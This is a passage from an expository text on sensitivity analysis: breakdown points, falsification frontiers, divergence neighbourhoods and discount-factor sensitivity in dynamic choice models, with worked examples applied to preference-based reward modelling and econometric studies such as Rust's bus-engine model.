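Local derivatives help readers who want a corrected estimate. Many readers only want to know whether a conclusion holds, and for them an analyst can work backwards. The analyst fixes the conclusion, keeps the data as they are, and weakens an assumption until the conclusion no longer follows. The smallest departure that has this effect is the breakdown point. According to Masten and Poirier (2019), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski introduced it in 1995, in an article on contaminated and corrupted data. (Statisticians already used the same term for the share of bad data that makes an estimator useless. Horowitz and Manski's version concerns what the data and the assumptions imply, so it matters even in an unlimited sample.)

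Suppose raters compare responses A and B, and 70% of the recorded choices favour A, so we conclude that most raters prefer A. If up to a share p of the records may be wrong in any way, the true share favouring A lies between 0.7 − p and 0.7 + p. In the worst case, every wrong record shows A where the rater wanted B, so the conclusion is certain to hold only if p is below 0.2.

Suppose the bad records are unrelated to what the raters wanted, as when a software fault overwrites a fraction p of the rows at random. The remaining rows are then a fair sample. If 70% of all rows show A, then even if every overwritten row is among them, A's share of the remaining rows is (0.7 − p)/(1 − p), which stays above one half until p reaches 0.4.

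Random flips are even less harmful. If every choice has the same chance e of being recorded backwards, and s is the true share for A, the recorded share is s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e. A recorded share of 0.7 gives s = (0.7 − e)/(1 − 2e), which is 0.75 for e = 0.1 and 0.83 for e = 0.2. Flips make A look less popular than it is, so the majority never reverses while e is below one half.

| What may be wrong with the records | True share for A | Breakdown point of "most prefer A" |
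|---|---|---|
| Up to a share p, in any way | At least 0.7 − p | p = 0.2 |
| Up to a share p, unrelated to what raters wanted | At least (0.7 − p)/(1 − p) | p = 0.4 |
| Every choice flips with chance e, below one half | (0.7 − e)/(1 − 2e) | None |

A breakdown point therefore means little unless the analyst states what kind of error it allows. Raters who click carelessly produce roughly random flips, but raters who prefer the longer response regardless of quality make errors mostly in the same direction, which only the top row of the table covers.

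Missing records raise a similar problem. Suppose raters skip 40% of comparisons and choose A in 70% of the rest. The conclusion that most prefer A then fails only if they would have chosen A in fewer than 20% of the skipped comparisons, 50 percentage points below the recorded share. Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to Missing Data Assumptions*, measured how missing outcomes differ from observed ones in much this way, by the largest gap between their distributions. They applied the method to wages missing from the US census. The rise in the returns to schooling between 1980 and 1990 was relatively robust to such differences, except among the lowest earners, but conclusions about changes between 1990 and 2000 were very sensitive to them.

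Kline and Santos also treated the breakdown point as something to estimate, with its own sampling error. In the example with arbitrary errors, 1,000 records would give a one-sided 95% lower limit of 67.6% for the recorded share, which implies a lower limit of 0.176 for the breakdown point. The lower limit is the one to report, because the danger is overstating robustness.

### Two assumptions at once

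The breakdown point for one assumption is calculated as if all the others were exactly true. Suppose A wins 70% of the recorded choices, and the conclusion is that raters prefer A in more than half of all comparisons. Suppose also that raters skip one comparison in five and that up to a fraction p of the recorded choices may be wrong. If the share for A is lower by d among skipped comparisons than the true share among answered ones, the overall share is at least 0.7 − p − 0.2d, and the conclusion survives as long as p + 0.2d is below 0.2. If the skipped comparisons resemble the others (d = 0), p can approach 0.2. If d is 0.5, p can only approach 0.1. Below p = 0.075, no pattern of skipping can overturn the conclusion, because the overall share would stay above one half even if raters preferred A in none of the skipped comparisons.

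The line p + 0.2d = 0.2 is a breakdown frontier, and Masten and Poirier call the combinations below it the robust region. In their procedure, the analyst chooses a quantity of interest, states the baseline assumptions, and gives each assumption a number that measures how far it is relaxed, from zero (it holds in full) to a value at which it imposes no restriction. The analyst then works out the range of values the quantity can take at each combination of relaxations, finds the combinations for which the whole range agrees with the conclusion, and estimates the edge of that region from the sample.

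Deciding how to measure the relaxation of an assumption requires most of the judgement. One can always suppose, as Horowitz and Manski did, that the assumption holds for a share 1 − t of the population and impose no restrictions on the rest. For a reward model, t could be the share of raters whose choices do not follow the Boltzmann rule.

Masten and Poirier's application uses a survey of young men in northern Uganda, where a rebel group abducted tens of thousands of youths to serve as soldiers. The sample contains 448 men with positive wages, of whom 160 had not been abducted. Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan, who led the survey, argued that the raiders took whomever they found, so abduction was as good as random among men of similar age and household size. Masten and Poirier relax this assumption with a number c, the most that a man's chance of avoiding abduction, given the wage he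 would earn in either case, may differ from the observed chance for men of his age group and household size.

If abduction was random, escaping it raises log wages by 0.21 on average (standard error 0.11). The conclusion that the average effect is not negative has an estimated breakdown point of c = 0.041, or about four percentage points.

The share of men who would earn more without abduction is harder to estimate, since nobody can observe the same man's wage both with and without it. Estimating it requires a second assumption, rank invariance, under which a man who would be at, say, the 30th percentile of wages after abduction would also be at the 30th percentile without it. Let t be the share of men for whom this may fail. With c and t both at zero, an estimated 67% of men would earn more without abduction, and the one-sided 95% interval starts at 48%.

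The frontiers show how much of that estimate depends on the assumptions. Allowing for sampling error, the claim that at least half of men benefit still holds if rank invariance fails for about a quarter of them, but only if abduction was exactly random. At c = 0.03, rank invariance must hold for everyone. The weaker claim that at least a quarter benefit holds even if rank invariance fails for about 70% of men, provided abduction was random, or with a c of up to about 0.10 if rank invariance holds. The claim that at least a tenth benefit holds even if rank invariance fails for everyone, provided abduction was random. With c as high as 0.06, that claim requires rank invariance to hold for only 30% of men.

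The slope of a frontier shows how much one assumption must be strengthened when the other is relaxed. When c is between about 0.04 and 0.06, allowing it to be one percentage point larger means that rank invariance must hold for roughly another 3% of men if the claim is about a tenth, and for nearly another 8% if it is about a quarter. The average effect involves no such trade-off, because it does not depend on which two possible wages belong to the same man.

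The data determine the frontier even when they leave the quantity of interest undetermined, so the analyst can estimate the frontier and put a confidence band around it. Masten and Poirier draw only a lower band, and in about 95% of large samples every combination beneath it preserves the conclusion. The band has to hold along the whole curve at once because different readers will look at different points on it.

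The frontier's formula involves maxima and minima, which create kinks where the ordinary bootstrap (re-estimating on many resamples of the data) gives the wrong answer. Masten and Poirier use a modified bootstrap that takes numerical derivatives with a step size the analyst must choose. In their application, the bands for a tenth and a quarter varied substantially with the step size, and they say that how to choose it needs more research. Their figures that allow for sampling error are therefore less firm than an ordinary confidence limit.

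### Assumptions the data already reject

Sometimes an analyst has to relax an assumption before the model can fit the data at all. In the earlier example of random flips, 70% of records favoured A. A flip rate between 0.3 and 0.5 would require the true share favouring A to be above 100%, so a model that assumes a rate in that range cannot fit the data.

The Bradley–Terry formula can fail in the same way. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The formula multiplies the odds, so raters should prefer A to C with odds of (7/3)² ≈ 5.4 to 1, or about 84% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 60% of the time, in a sample large enough to rule out chance, no set of scores fits all three figures.

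Analysts often report the best-fitting estimate even when the data reject their model, arguing that a large enough sample will reject almost any model. Masten and Poirier (2020), in *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models*, reply that some weaker version of the assumptions is always consistent with the data. They also cite James Heckman and Joseph Hotz, who found that models that failed specification tests gave estimates much further from experimental results than models that passed did.

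Their alternative is to report the falsification point, which is the smallest relaxation of the assumption that makes the model consistent with the data. Suppose that in each of the three comparisons, a share of the records, up to p, may be wrong. The Bradley–Terry formula can then fit only if p is at least 0.097, and at that value the true shares would be 60.3%, 60.3% and 69.7%.

With two relaxations, the falsification point becomes a falsification frontier. Here p applies only to the comparisons of A with B and B with C, and q is the share of wrong records in the comparison of A with C. If q is zero, p must be at least 0.15, and if p is zero, q must be at least 0.245. Along the frontier, the reward gap between A and C runs from 0.41 to 1.69. Masten and Poirier call such a range the falsification adaptive set, and recommend reporting it when the data reject the baseline model. The analyst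 then does not have to decide how large a relaxation to allow.

The breakdown point is the largest p at which a conclusion still holds. For the conclusion that A deserves a higher score than C, it is 0.2 if p is the same for all three comparisons. Below p = 0.097, the Bradley–Terry formula cannot fit the data. Between 0.097 and 0.2, it fits, and every set of scores that fits puts A above C. Above 0.2, some sets put C first. Without the formula, the direct comparison alone (60% for A) would support the conclusion only up to p = 0.1, so half of the conclusion's tolerance for bad records comes from the Bradley–Terry assumption.

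A model can fit the data and still be wrong. If raters respond to length, and A is longer than B and B longer than C, all three shares may satisfy the formula exactly even though the scores measure length. A falsification frontier also cannot show which assumption failed. In the example, the smaller relaxation is in the comparisons of A with B and B with C, but the errors may be in the comparison of A with C.

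### Letting the noise take any nearby shape

The noise distribution can depart from the logistic curve in infinitely many ways, so a single number such as p or c does not obviously suit it. Tamer's example in the previous section dropped the curve altogether. Christensen and Connault (2023), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, relax the assumed distribution only partly. They let the noise follow any distribution within a chosen distance of the assumed one, and compute the smallest and largest values the quantity of interest can then take.

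They measure distance with a divergence. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for an alternative density f and an assumed density f* is

D = ∫ f(u) log[f(u)/f*(u)] du

The divergence between two distributions is zero when they are the same. For two normal distributions with unit variance and means that differ by μ, it equals μ²/2, so a divergence of 0.01 corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.14 standard deviations. The neighbourhood of size δ contains every distribution whose divergence from the assumed one is at most δ.

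In the 70% example, the reward gap between A and B is 0.85 if the noise is logistic. Other noise distributions give different gaps, even if they also favour neither response, with half of the distribution on each side of zero. Across all such distributions with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most δ from the logistic, the gap ranges from 0.63 to 1.10 for δ = 0.01 and from 0.29 to 1.76 for δ = 0.1. It stays positive however large δ becomes, because noise that favours neither response can produce a 70% majority only if the gap is positive. As in Tamer's example, the shape of the noise distribution affects the size of the gap but not the ranking.

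In a larger model the calculation has an inner and an outer part. For given preference parameters θ, the inner part looks for the distribution in the neighbourhood that makes the quantity of interest smallest while still reproducing the observed choice probabilities P. Let k be the quantity as a function of the noise, let g be the choices that the model predicts for each draw of the noise, and let E* be an average under the assumed distribution. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the smallest value is the maximum over η > 0 and λ of

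−η log E*[exp(−(k + λ′g)/η)] − ηδ − λ′P

Here λ has one entry for each observed probability, and η is the price of moving away from the assumed distribution. A search over all distributions thus becomes a search over a fixed list of numbers, which a computer can do quickly because the problem is convex. The outer part repeats this for different values of θ and keeps the lowest result. It is slower and can get stuck in a local optimum. A matching calculation gives the largest value. As δ grows, the two limits approach those the analyst would get with no assumption about the shape of the noise. (Gumbel noise has tails too thick for the Kullback–Leibler version in some models, so Christensen and Connault also use a variant that penalises extreme departures more heavily.)

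In a 2021 version of the article, Christensen and Connault apply the method to a study of marriage in the United States by Pierre-André Chiappori, Bernard Salanié and Yoram Weiss. The study's model is a logit in which people choose a type of partner or stay single, and each option has a Gumbel shock. The study estimated what white women gain in the marriage market from finishing college rather than leaving with some college education. The gain was significantly negative for the earliest cohorts, born from 1941, and significantly positive for the latest, born up to 1968.

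At δ = 0.01 the possible values include both signs in every cohort, so we can no longer tell from the data whether the gain changed sign. The distributions that produce these values are close to the logit's. Christensen and Connault's plot of the differences between shocks is nearly indistinguishable from the logistic curve, and at the parameters behind the extreme values, going back to Gumbel noise changes the predicted match probabilities by no more than about one percentage point. Evidence about how people behave therefore couldn't justify choosing the logit over these alternatives.

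Most of the fragility comes from re-estimating the preference parameters for each noise distribution. When Christensen and Connault keep these parameters at their original estimates and let the noise take any shape with the same mean and variance, the range of the gain is about as wide as the full range at δ = 0.01. When the parameters can adjust, the range is far wider, because this model has as many preference parameters as choice probabilities, so it can fit the data under any of these distributions. As with the discount factor, changing the noise without refitting the rewards can give misleading results.

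Christensen and Connault add the restriction that rotating or reversing the order of the options leaves the joint distribution of the shocks unchanged. This narrows the ranges by about two-thirds for the smaller neighbourhoods, and at δ = 0.01 there is again evidence that the gain rose across cohorts.

Other conclusions hold under much larger departures from the assumptions. In a 2019 draft, Christensen and Connault simulate a market that two firms can enter. With normal noise, a tax cuts the probability of a monopoly from 0.75 to 0.143. If the noise can have any distribution with mean zero that fits the observed choices, the probability after the tax lies between 0 and 0.379. So 0.143 is unreliable, but the tax still cuts the probability of a monopoly by at least roughly half. A local derivative approximates these limits only for very small δ, because it ignores restrictions that bind only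 at larger δ.

The same draft simulates a dynamic choice model with a discount factor of 0.95. Under Gumbel noise, a subsidy that cuts the cost of entry by 10% raises the chance that an inactive firm enters a strong market from 0.936 to 0.950. Under other noise distributions, the chance with the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.936 to 1. The analyst can be sure that the subsidy does not reduce entry, but not how much it raises entry, if at all.

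### A conclusion without a margin

*Stochastic Frontier Meets Breakdown Frontier* (Acerenza and Rosas, 2026) applies Masten and Poirier's approach to models of productive efficiency. In these models, the logarithm of a farm's output equals the logarithm of the most its inputs could produce, plus random noise, minus a non-negative term for inefficiency. The analyst observes only the combined error and relies on assumed distributions to separate noise from inefficiency. The paper lets the true density of the inefficiency term differ from the assumed one by up to c at any point, and the density of the noise by up to b.

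The data cover 43 rice producers in the Philippines from 1990 to 1997. For a farm with the median error, estimated efficiency is 0.835 if inefficiency follows a truncated normal distribution. The paper calls the conclusion "efficiency is at least 0.835" fragile because it tolerates no relaxation of this assumption, but that follows from setting the threshold equal to the estimate. In the same way, if 70% of records favour A, the claim that at least 70% of raters prefer A has a breakdown point of zero.

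Lower thresholds are more informative. The table gives the largest b that preserves each conclusion for the median error.

| Assumed inefficiency distribution | Estimate | At least 0.70, c = 0 | At least 0.70, c = 0.10 | At least 0.80, c = 0 | At least 0.80, c = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal | 0.835 | 0.128 | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Half-normal | 0.803 | 0.096 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The claim that the farm is at least 80% efficient is fragile. It leaves little room for error under the truncated normal and none under the half-normal, but a reader of the usual output would see only the estimates, 0.835 and 0.803. The claim that the farm is at least 70% efficient leaves some room for error under both, as long as the inefficiency distribution is close to right.

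These figures could understate or overstate how fragile the conclusions are. Acerenza and Rosas estimate the production relationship once, under the baseline, and do not re-estimate it for each relaxation. This could hide some fragility, since re-estimation was the main source of it in the marriage study. However, their lower limit for efficiency divides the smallest possible numerator by the largest possible denominator. The same pair of distributions may not produce both, so this limit can make conclusions look more fragile than they are.

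### The choice of scale

The results of all these methods depend on how the analyst measures a departure from the assumption. Masten and Poirier concede that a conclusion can be robust on one measure and not on another, and that it is hard to choose a measure people can interpret. The conclusion "most prefer A" fails at 0.2, at 0.4 or never, depending on the kind of error, so an analyst who wanted it to look robust could report only the random flips.

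One way to judge a breakdown point is to compare it with variation in the data. In the Ugandan study, c would have to reach about 0.73 before the assumption of random abduction imposed no restriction, and the breakdown point of 0.041 looks tiny by comparison. Masten and Poirier prefer to look at how much the estimated chance of escaping abduction changes when they leave out a measured variable. It changes by up to 0.0625 without age and by up to 0.0403 without household size. An unmeasured influence as strong as age could therefore overturn the conclusion about the average wage effect, and one as strong as household size would come very close. After allowing for sampling error, they judge that conclusion not robust. By the same standard, the claim that at least a tenth of men benefit holds up well.

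This gives readers something concrete to argue about, but the benchmark depends on which variables the survey included. Masten and Poirier use two, each coded only as above or below the median. Unmeasured influences may not be similarly strong.

Other replies try to make the scale easier to read, though a reader still has to decide which departures are plausible. The Kullback–Leibler divergence stays the same if an analyst switches from dollars to thousands of dollars. Differences between densities do depend on units, so Acerenza and Rosas suggest dividing b and c by the peak of the assumed density. Christensen and Connault recommend plotting the worst-case distribution and reporting how far the model's predictions fall from the observed choices when the worst-case parameters are combined with the assumed noise. In the marriage study this gap averages 0.01 at δ = 0.01 and 0.24 at δ = 10,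 which shows that the second neighbourhood allows far more drastic changes. Christensen and Connault also repeated the analysis with two other divergences and found much the same results.

For preference data, analysts can estimate how often raters flip at random by repeating questions. If raters see the same pair twice and flip their choice independently each time with probability e, they contradict themselves with probability 2e(1 − e). Contradictions in 18% of pairs would imply e = 0.1 and, in the running example, a true share of 75% for A. But a rater who is drawn to longer responses will probably choose the same one both times, so repeated questions are little help in measuring errors that all go in the same direction. To estimate those errors, an analyst could have raters reconsider a random sample of the pairs with more time and better information, then compare the breakdown point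 of 0.2 with the share of choices that change.

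## The discount factor in estimates from real choices

Anyone who infers rewards from sequences of choices must first set a discount factor. Economists usually pick a plausible value, such as 0.95, or one that related papers have used. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, point out that these values often lack an economic justification. Economists have worked on this problem for decades, so their models of engine replacement and shopping are the closest precedent for a reward model that has to assume how patient people are.

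### Why choices alone do not reveal it

Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved that choices alone do not identify the discount factor γ in a dynamic discrete choice model. For any 0 ≤ γ < 1, some set of rewards reproduces the observed choices exactly.

Suppose the manager of a bus garage decides every month whether to keep or replace each engine. He replaces 2% of low-mileage engines and 10% of high-mileage ones. If he keeps a low-mileage engine, it has an even chance of reaching high mileage by next month. A high-mileage engine stays that way, and a replacement starts next month at low mileage. Let replacing have a reward of zero in both states, and let the noise be logistic with a scale of one. The reward for keeping an engine in state s is then

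r(keep, s) = log[P(keep | s) / P(replace | s)] + γ{E[log P(replace | s′)] − log P(replace | low)}

where s′ is next month's state if he keeps the engine. The first term is how strongly he leans towards keeping. The second adds back what keeping an ageing engine costs him later.

| γ | Replacement cost avoided by keeping | Extra monthly cost at high mileage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.89 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 4.29 | 1.29 |
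| 0.9 | 4.62 | 0.97 |
| 0.9999 | 4.70 | 0.89 |

All four rows imply exactly the same choices. A manager who ignores the future replaces old engines only because they are expensive to run now, so the extra monthly cost has to be large. A patient manager also considers costs in later months, so a smaller monthly cost explains the same behaviour.

### Variation that can reveal it

An analyst can learn more from anything that changes a person's future without changing their present rewards. Economists call the assumption that present rewards don't change an exclusion restriction. For example, the manager might occasionally hear that a low-mileage bus faces a hard month, which raises its chance of high mileage next month from 0.5 to 0.9 but adds no cost now. If he ignores the future, he will still replace 2% of these buses' engines.

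Suppose he replaces 3.5% instead, which lowers the log odds of keeping by 0.575. Replacing leads to the same state whatever the engine's mileage, so the usual replacement rates imply that a low-mileage engine is worth log(0.10/0.02) = 1.61 more than a high-mileage one, for any γ. The hard month therefore lowers the future value of keeping by 0.4 × 1.61 = 0.644, so γ is 0.575/0.644, or about 0.89.

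Abbring and Daljord cite published studies that use similar variation. In these studies, the expected quality of future games affects who buys a console today, and the expected resale price of a textbook affects who buys a copy. Abbring and Daljord prove that one such restriction generally only narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, once values near one are ruled out. Many economists have assumed that it is enough to determine the factor. For example, if some news raises the value of an action by 1 next period and lowers it by 1 the period after, the response is γ − γ², which is 0.24 whether γ is 0.4 or 0.6. Problems in which one action ends or resets the process, as in the bus garage, have a single solution.

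Exclusion restrictions also make the model testable. The model can fit any pattern of choices without them, but there may be no discount factor that satisfies a given restriction. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2024 proof by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons is another way to identify both their rewards and their discount factors.

These results assume that the distribution of the noise is known. Andriy Norets and Xun Tang dropped that assumption in a model where the rewards have a parametric form. They showed that if the noise can follow any continuous distribution that meets the usual independence condition, every discount factor between zero and one is possible again.

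Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, use exclusion restrictions built into the standard model of brand loyalty and find that shoppers look ahead, but are more impatient than the real interest rate would imply. Lau (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, reports that the discount factors estimated in a 2022 version of the study ranged from 0.357 for mayonnaise to 0.999 for peanut butter. Shoppers are probably not that much more patient about peanut butter, so some of the spread may come from sampling error or the model's other assumptions. Even so, an analyst who fixes a discount factor for a new product would struggle to defend any narrow range.

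### A derivative without re-estimation

If the data contain no useful exclusion restriction, the analyst can at least report how fast the results change with the discount factor. Lau shows how to calculate this for models in which people plan ahead.

Fitting such a model means choosing reward parameters θ and a list V, with one value for each state, to maximise the log-likelihood L(θ, V; γ). The values must also satisfy the Bellman equation V = F(θ, V; γ), under which the value of a state equals what a person can expect from that state onwards. Writing derivatives as subscripts, and giving each state's constraint a Lagrange multiplier in the list λ, the best fit satisfies

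L_θ − F_θ′λ = 0

L_V + (I − F_V)′λ = 0

V − F = 0

These equations must still hold after a small change in γ, so θ, V and λ have to move together. Differentiating each equation with respect to γ gives a system that is linear in the three unknown rates of change. The last equation, for instance, becomes

(I − F_V) dV/dγ = F_θ dθ/dγ + F_γ

The coefficients are all derivatives evaluated at the existing estimate, so the analyst can find dθ/dγ by solving the system once, without refitting the model. With 90 mileage states and two cost parameters, the system has 182 equations.

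The analyst finds a prediction's sensitivity by differentiating the Bellman equation for the new circumstances in the same way and substituting dθ/dγ. Jørgensen's full formula is the special case where the estimate minimises a weighted sum of squared gaps and has no separate constraint. Like the earlier derivatives, Lau's method requires a smooth objective with a single best fit, so it has the same difficulty with large neural networks.

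### Harold Zurcher's buses

In 1987 Rust published a model of the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of replacing bus engines in Madison, Wisconsin. The data are monthly, and Rust's main results use a discount factor of 0.9999. Lau re-estimated the model for one group of buses, with maintenance costs proportional to mileage. He then calculated the effect of making maintenance 10% cheaper. The table shows his estimates, with elasticities in brackets. An elasticity is the percentage change in a result for a 1% rise in γ.

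| γ | Replacement cost | Maintenance cost | Replacement probability at the highest mileage, after the cut | Average welfare gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 7.98 (0.2) | 0.012 (−4.8) | 0.097 (−1.2) | 0.31 (0.3) |
| 0.95 | 8.57 (1.6) | 0.005 (−11.6) | 0.078 (−3.4) | 0.37 (5.9) |
| 0.99 | 9.64 (4.9) | 0.003 (−20.7) | 0.064 (−6.2) | 0.93 (77) |
| 0.999 | 10.15 (6.5) | 0.002 (−24.2) | 0.061 (−7.3) | 7.48 (974) |
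| 0.9999 | 10.21 (6.7) | 0.002 (−24.6) | 0.060 (−7.4) | 73.1 (9,973) |

The last row is easier to interpret for a small fall in γ, because a 1% rise from 0.9999 would take γ above one. Lowering γ by 0.001 reduces the estimated replacement cost by about 0.7% and raises the estimated maintenance cost by about 2.5%.

Lau checked the derivatives by lowering γ by 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 and re-estimating. For the two costs and the replacement probability, the error was under 1% in almost every case and never above 1.2%. For welfare, the derivative was inaccurate when γ was close to one. The error was 64% when γ was lowered by 0.01 from 0.99, and 99% when it was lowered by only 0.0001 from 0.9999.

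Most of this failure comes from how the welfare measure sums future gains. A constant gain of g per month has a total value of g/(1 − γ). Moving from 0.9999 to 0.9998 doubles 1 − γ and so halves the total, but a straight line drawn at 0.9999 predicts a fall almost to zero. Multiplying the totals by 1 − γ turns them into monthly gains, which are 0.0073 at 0.9999 and 0.0075 at 0.999. The monthly gain has an elasticity of about −26 at 0.9999, close to that of the maintenance cost. A straight line for the monthly gain, converted back into a total, predicts 7.48 at 0.999, which matches the re-estimated figure. Reports on reward models with a discount factor near one could avoid this problem by giving values per step.

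The derivatives also become unreliable for larger changes in the discount factor. Extrapolating from 0.9999 with the derivative gives a replacement cost of 6.8 at 0.95, but re-estimating the model gives 8.6. In monthly data, a discount factor of 0.99 already corresponds to an interest rate of about 13% a year, so changes of 0.01 may be enough for a bus company, but they would not be enough for shoppers whose discount factors might lie anywhere between the values for mayonnaise and peanut butter.

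In a second application, Lau used a model of marriage in China by Chen and Choo, which fixes γ at 0.95. The results of interest are differences in surplus (roughly, the gain from marrying) between types of couple. The derivative's median error was 0.04% at γ = 0.945 and 2.2% at 0.97. A few differences close to zero had errors of several hundred per cent, so the derivative is unreliable for judging which of two types of couple has the larger surplus when their surpluses are similar.

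### Bounds over a range of discount factors

For larger changes, economists often re-estimate the model at two or three nearby discount factors. The results usually move steadily in one direction, but that trend may not continue. Lau works out the conditions under which it must continue.

The simplest case is a model in which one action resets or ends the process. If the analyst estimates the choice probabilities first and then holds them fixed, each reward changes at a constant rate as γ rises. In the bus garage, the avoided replacement cost rises by 0.80 for each unit of γ, and the extra running cost falls by 0.80. Lau also shows that if people are least likely to choose the reset action just after a reset, the rewards of the other actions never fall as γ rises. Zurcher's data meet this condition because he was least likely to replace a new engine.

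If a result only rises or only falls as the discount factor increases, its values at the two ends of a range of discount factors bound its values in between. The analyst can also use bisection to find the breakdown point, the discount factor at which a conclusion stops holding. For example, the claim that Zurcher's replacement cost is above 9 fails at γ = 0.95 and holds at 0.99. The analyst would next fit the model at 0.97, keep the half of the interval in which the answer changes, and repeat. Six fits would locate the breakdown point to within 0.001.

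Rust's model has only two cost parameters for 90 mileage states, so it cannot reproduce every choice frequency exactly, and its maximum-likelihood estimates do not change at a constant rate as the discount factor rises. The estimated replacement cost rises about thirty times as steeply at a discount factor of 0.9999 as at 0.85. Lau therefore estimated the costs at discount factors from 0 to 0.9999 in steps of 0.0001. The replacement cost rose and the maintenance cost fell throughout this range.

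Lau suggests treating γ as a variable when an analyst does not know whether a result moves in only one direction as γ increases. An optimiser then searches for the smallest and largest values of the result, subject to the equations for the best fit. Each pair of bounds below took less than a minute to compute.

| Range of γ | Replacement cost | Replacement probability at the highest mileage, after the cut |
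|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 7.810–7.895 | 0.102–0.110 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 7.810–8.151 | 0.089–0.110 |
| 0.7 to 0.95 | 7.810–8.572 | 0.078–0.110 |

These ranges leave out Rust's own discount factor of 0.9999. The estimated replacement cost rises with the discount factor throughout, so including that value would raise the cost's upper bound to 10.208. The last 0.05 of the discount factor's range would then account for about two-thirds of the width of the cost's range. The optimiser can also stop at a local solution and return bounds that are too narrow, so Lau recommends starting it from several points.

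As γ rises, predictions about new circumstances can reverse direction even when the estimated costs keep moving the same way. Raising γ changes the estimated costs, and it also makes Zurcher give more weight to the future when he responds to cheaper maintenance. In this model the two effects have opposite signs, and which is stronger can depend on the mileage and the discount factor. After the 10% cut, the replacement probabilities at three mileages follow curves of different shapes as γ rises, although all three vary fairly little.

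The two-mileage garage has a similar offset. If the extra running cost falls by 10%, the predicted share of high-mileage engines that the manager replaces falls from 10% to 8.6% when γ is zero, and to 8.1% when γ is 0.9999. This prediction barely depends on γ, although the estimated running cost at 0.9999 is only about half of what it is at zero.

### Predictions that survive

Even when the analyst knows the discount factor, choices do not determine all the rewards. Subtracting h(s) when a person leaves state s and adding γh(s′) when they arrive in s′ does not change behaviour, as explained in the first section. Rawat and Rust quote work by Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues (2021), who found that some important classes of predictions are still the same for every reward that fits the data.

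We can check a prediction by asking whether the h terms still cancel after the proposed change. If a government pays people a known amount for taking some action, the payment is the same under every candidate reward. The rewards still differ only by terms that cancel, so they all predict the same response. Removing an action also leaves the terms for the remaining actions unchanged. But if the rules for moving between states change, the expected value of h(s′) changes, and rewards that fitted equally well can predict different behaviour.

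A percentage change in the reward of one action causes the same problem, because it rescales the h terms for that action but not those for the others. Lau's 10% cut in maintenance costs, for example, relies on the assumption that replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage. If worn engines had a lower trade-in value, Zurcher would have an extra reason to keep them. The model omits this reason, so it would underestimate maintenance costs, and 10% of the estimate would be too small a cut.

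When γ is also unknown, fewer predictions still hold. If the bus garage unexpectedly pays its manager a bonus of 1 for each high-mileage engine he keeps, for one month, his later payoffs don't change. The log odds of keeping therefore rise by exactly 1, and replacements fall from 10% to 3.9%, whatever his discount factor. If the bonus is permanent, replacements fall to 3.9% when γ is zero but to 0.9% when γ is 0.9, because a patient manager also counts later bonuses.

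### Confidence intervals for an assumed discount factor

The confidence intervals of van der Laan and colleagues, which the first section introduced, take the discount factor as known. Differences in value between policies do not depend on which fitting reward is the true one, because the h terms change the value of every policy by the same amount. The logarithm of each observed choice probability can therefore stand in for the unknown reward, but only if the comparison uses the same discount factor and transition rules as the behaviour. (The next section covers a theorem by Skalse and Abate on what can go wrong when the discount factor differs.)

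Analysts often estimate the choice probabilities and transitions with flexible machine-learning methods, which introduce bias by smoothing the data. The method of van der Laan and colleagues calculates the quantity of interest from these estimates, then adds an average correction that cancels the leading part of the bias. It uses separate data for the two steps. In simulations with 10,000 sequences of choices, the correction reduced the bias for one target from 0.082 to 0.014, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 97% of runs. For a harder target, in which the person reoptimises after losing an option, the intervals contained the true value in 94% of runs.

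A November 2026 revision applied the method to two older economic studies and repeated each analysis at three discount factors. One dataset covers 731 spells of illness among American workers, who decided each day whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. The analysis estimates what would happen if nobody could see a doctor in the first three days of illness. The table gives estimates with 95% intervals. The rewards are for the first day of illness, relative to working without seeing a doctor.

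| | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in value from the restriction | 0.38 (0.31 to 0.46) | 0.38 (0.29 to 0.47) | 0.41 (0.29 to 0.53) |
| Reward for staying off work, no doctor | 0.18 (−0.08 to 0.43) | 0.46 (0.15 to 0.77) | 0.86 (0.35 to 1.37) |
| Reward for staying off work and seeing a doctor | −1.56 (−1.99 to −1.13) | −1.09 (−1.68 to −0.50) | −0.40 (−1.29 to 0.48) |

The discount factor barely affects the change in value, but it does affect the individual rewards. At 0.90, an analyst would conclude that staying off work and seeing a doctor is clearly worse than going to work, and could not tell whether staying off work without seeing a doctor is better or worse. At 0.99, both conclusions are reversed. The intervals do not account for uncertainty about which discount factor is right.

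The other dataset covers 2,104 couples choosing whether to use contraception. The estimated change in value from removing sterilisation from their options rises from 0.35 at γ = 0.90 to 0.44 at γ = 0.99, so differences between policies are not always as stable as in the illness data. Removing an option cannot help someone who chooses well, but the estimated change is positive in both studies because the values leave out the private shocks. On the economists' reading, these shocks are real reasons for choosing a doctor or sterilisation, so the positive figures do not mean that the restrictions would make people better off.

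## What theorems say about learning rewards from a wrong model of behaviour

Each sensitivity described so far applies to one model fitted to one dataset. Lau could calculate how fast Zurcher's estimated replacement cost changes with the discount factor, but that does not show how another person's reward would respond. Theorems can cover every reward function and a whole family of behavioural models at once. To get that generality, researchers have to consider worst cases or make strong assumptions, and researchers who made different choices have reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

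### Wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an analyst who distrusts every behavioural model cannot instead learn a model and the reward together from behaviour alone, even by preferring simple explanations.

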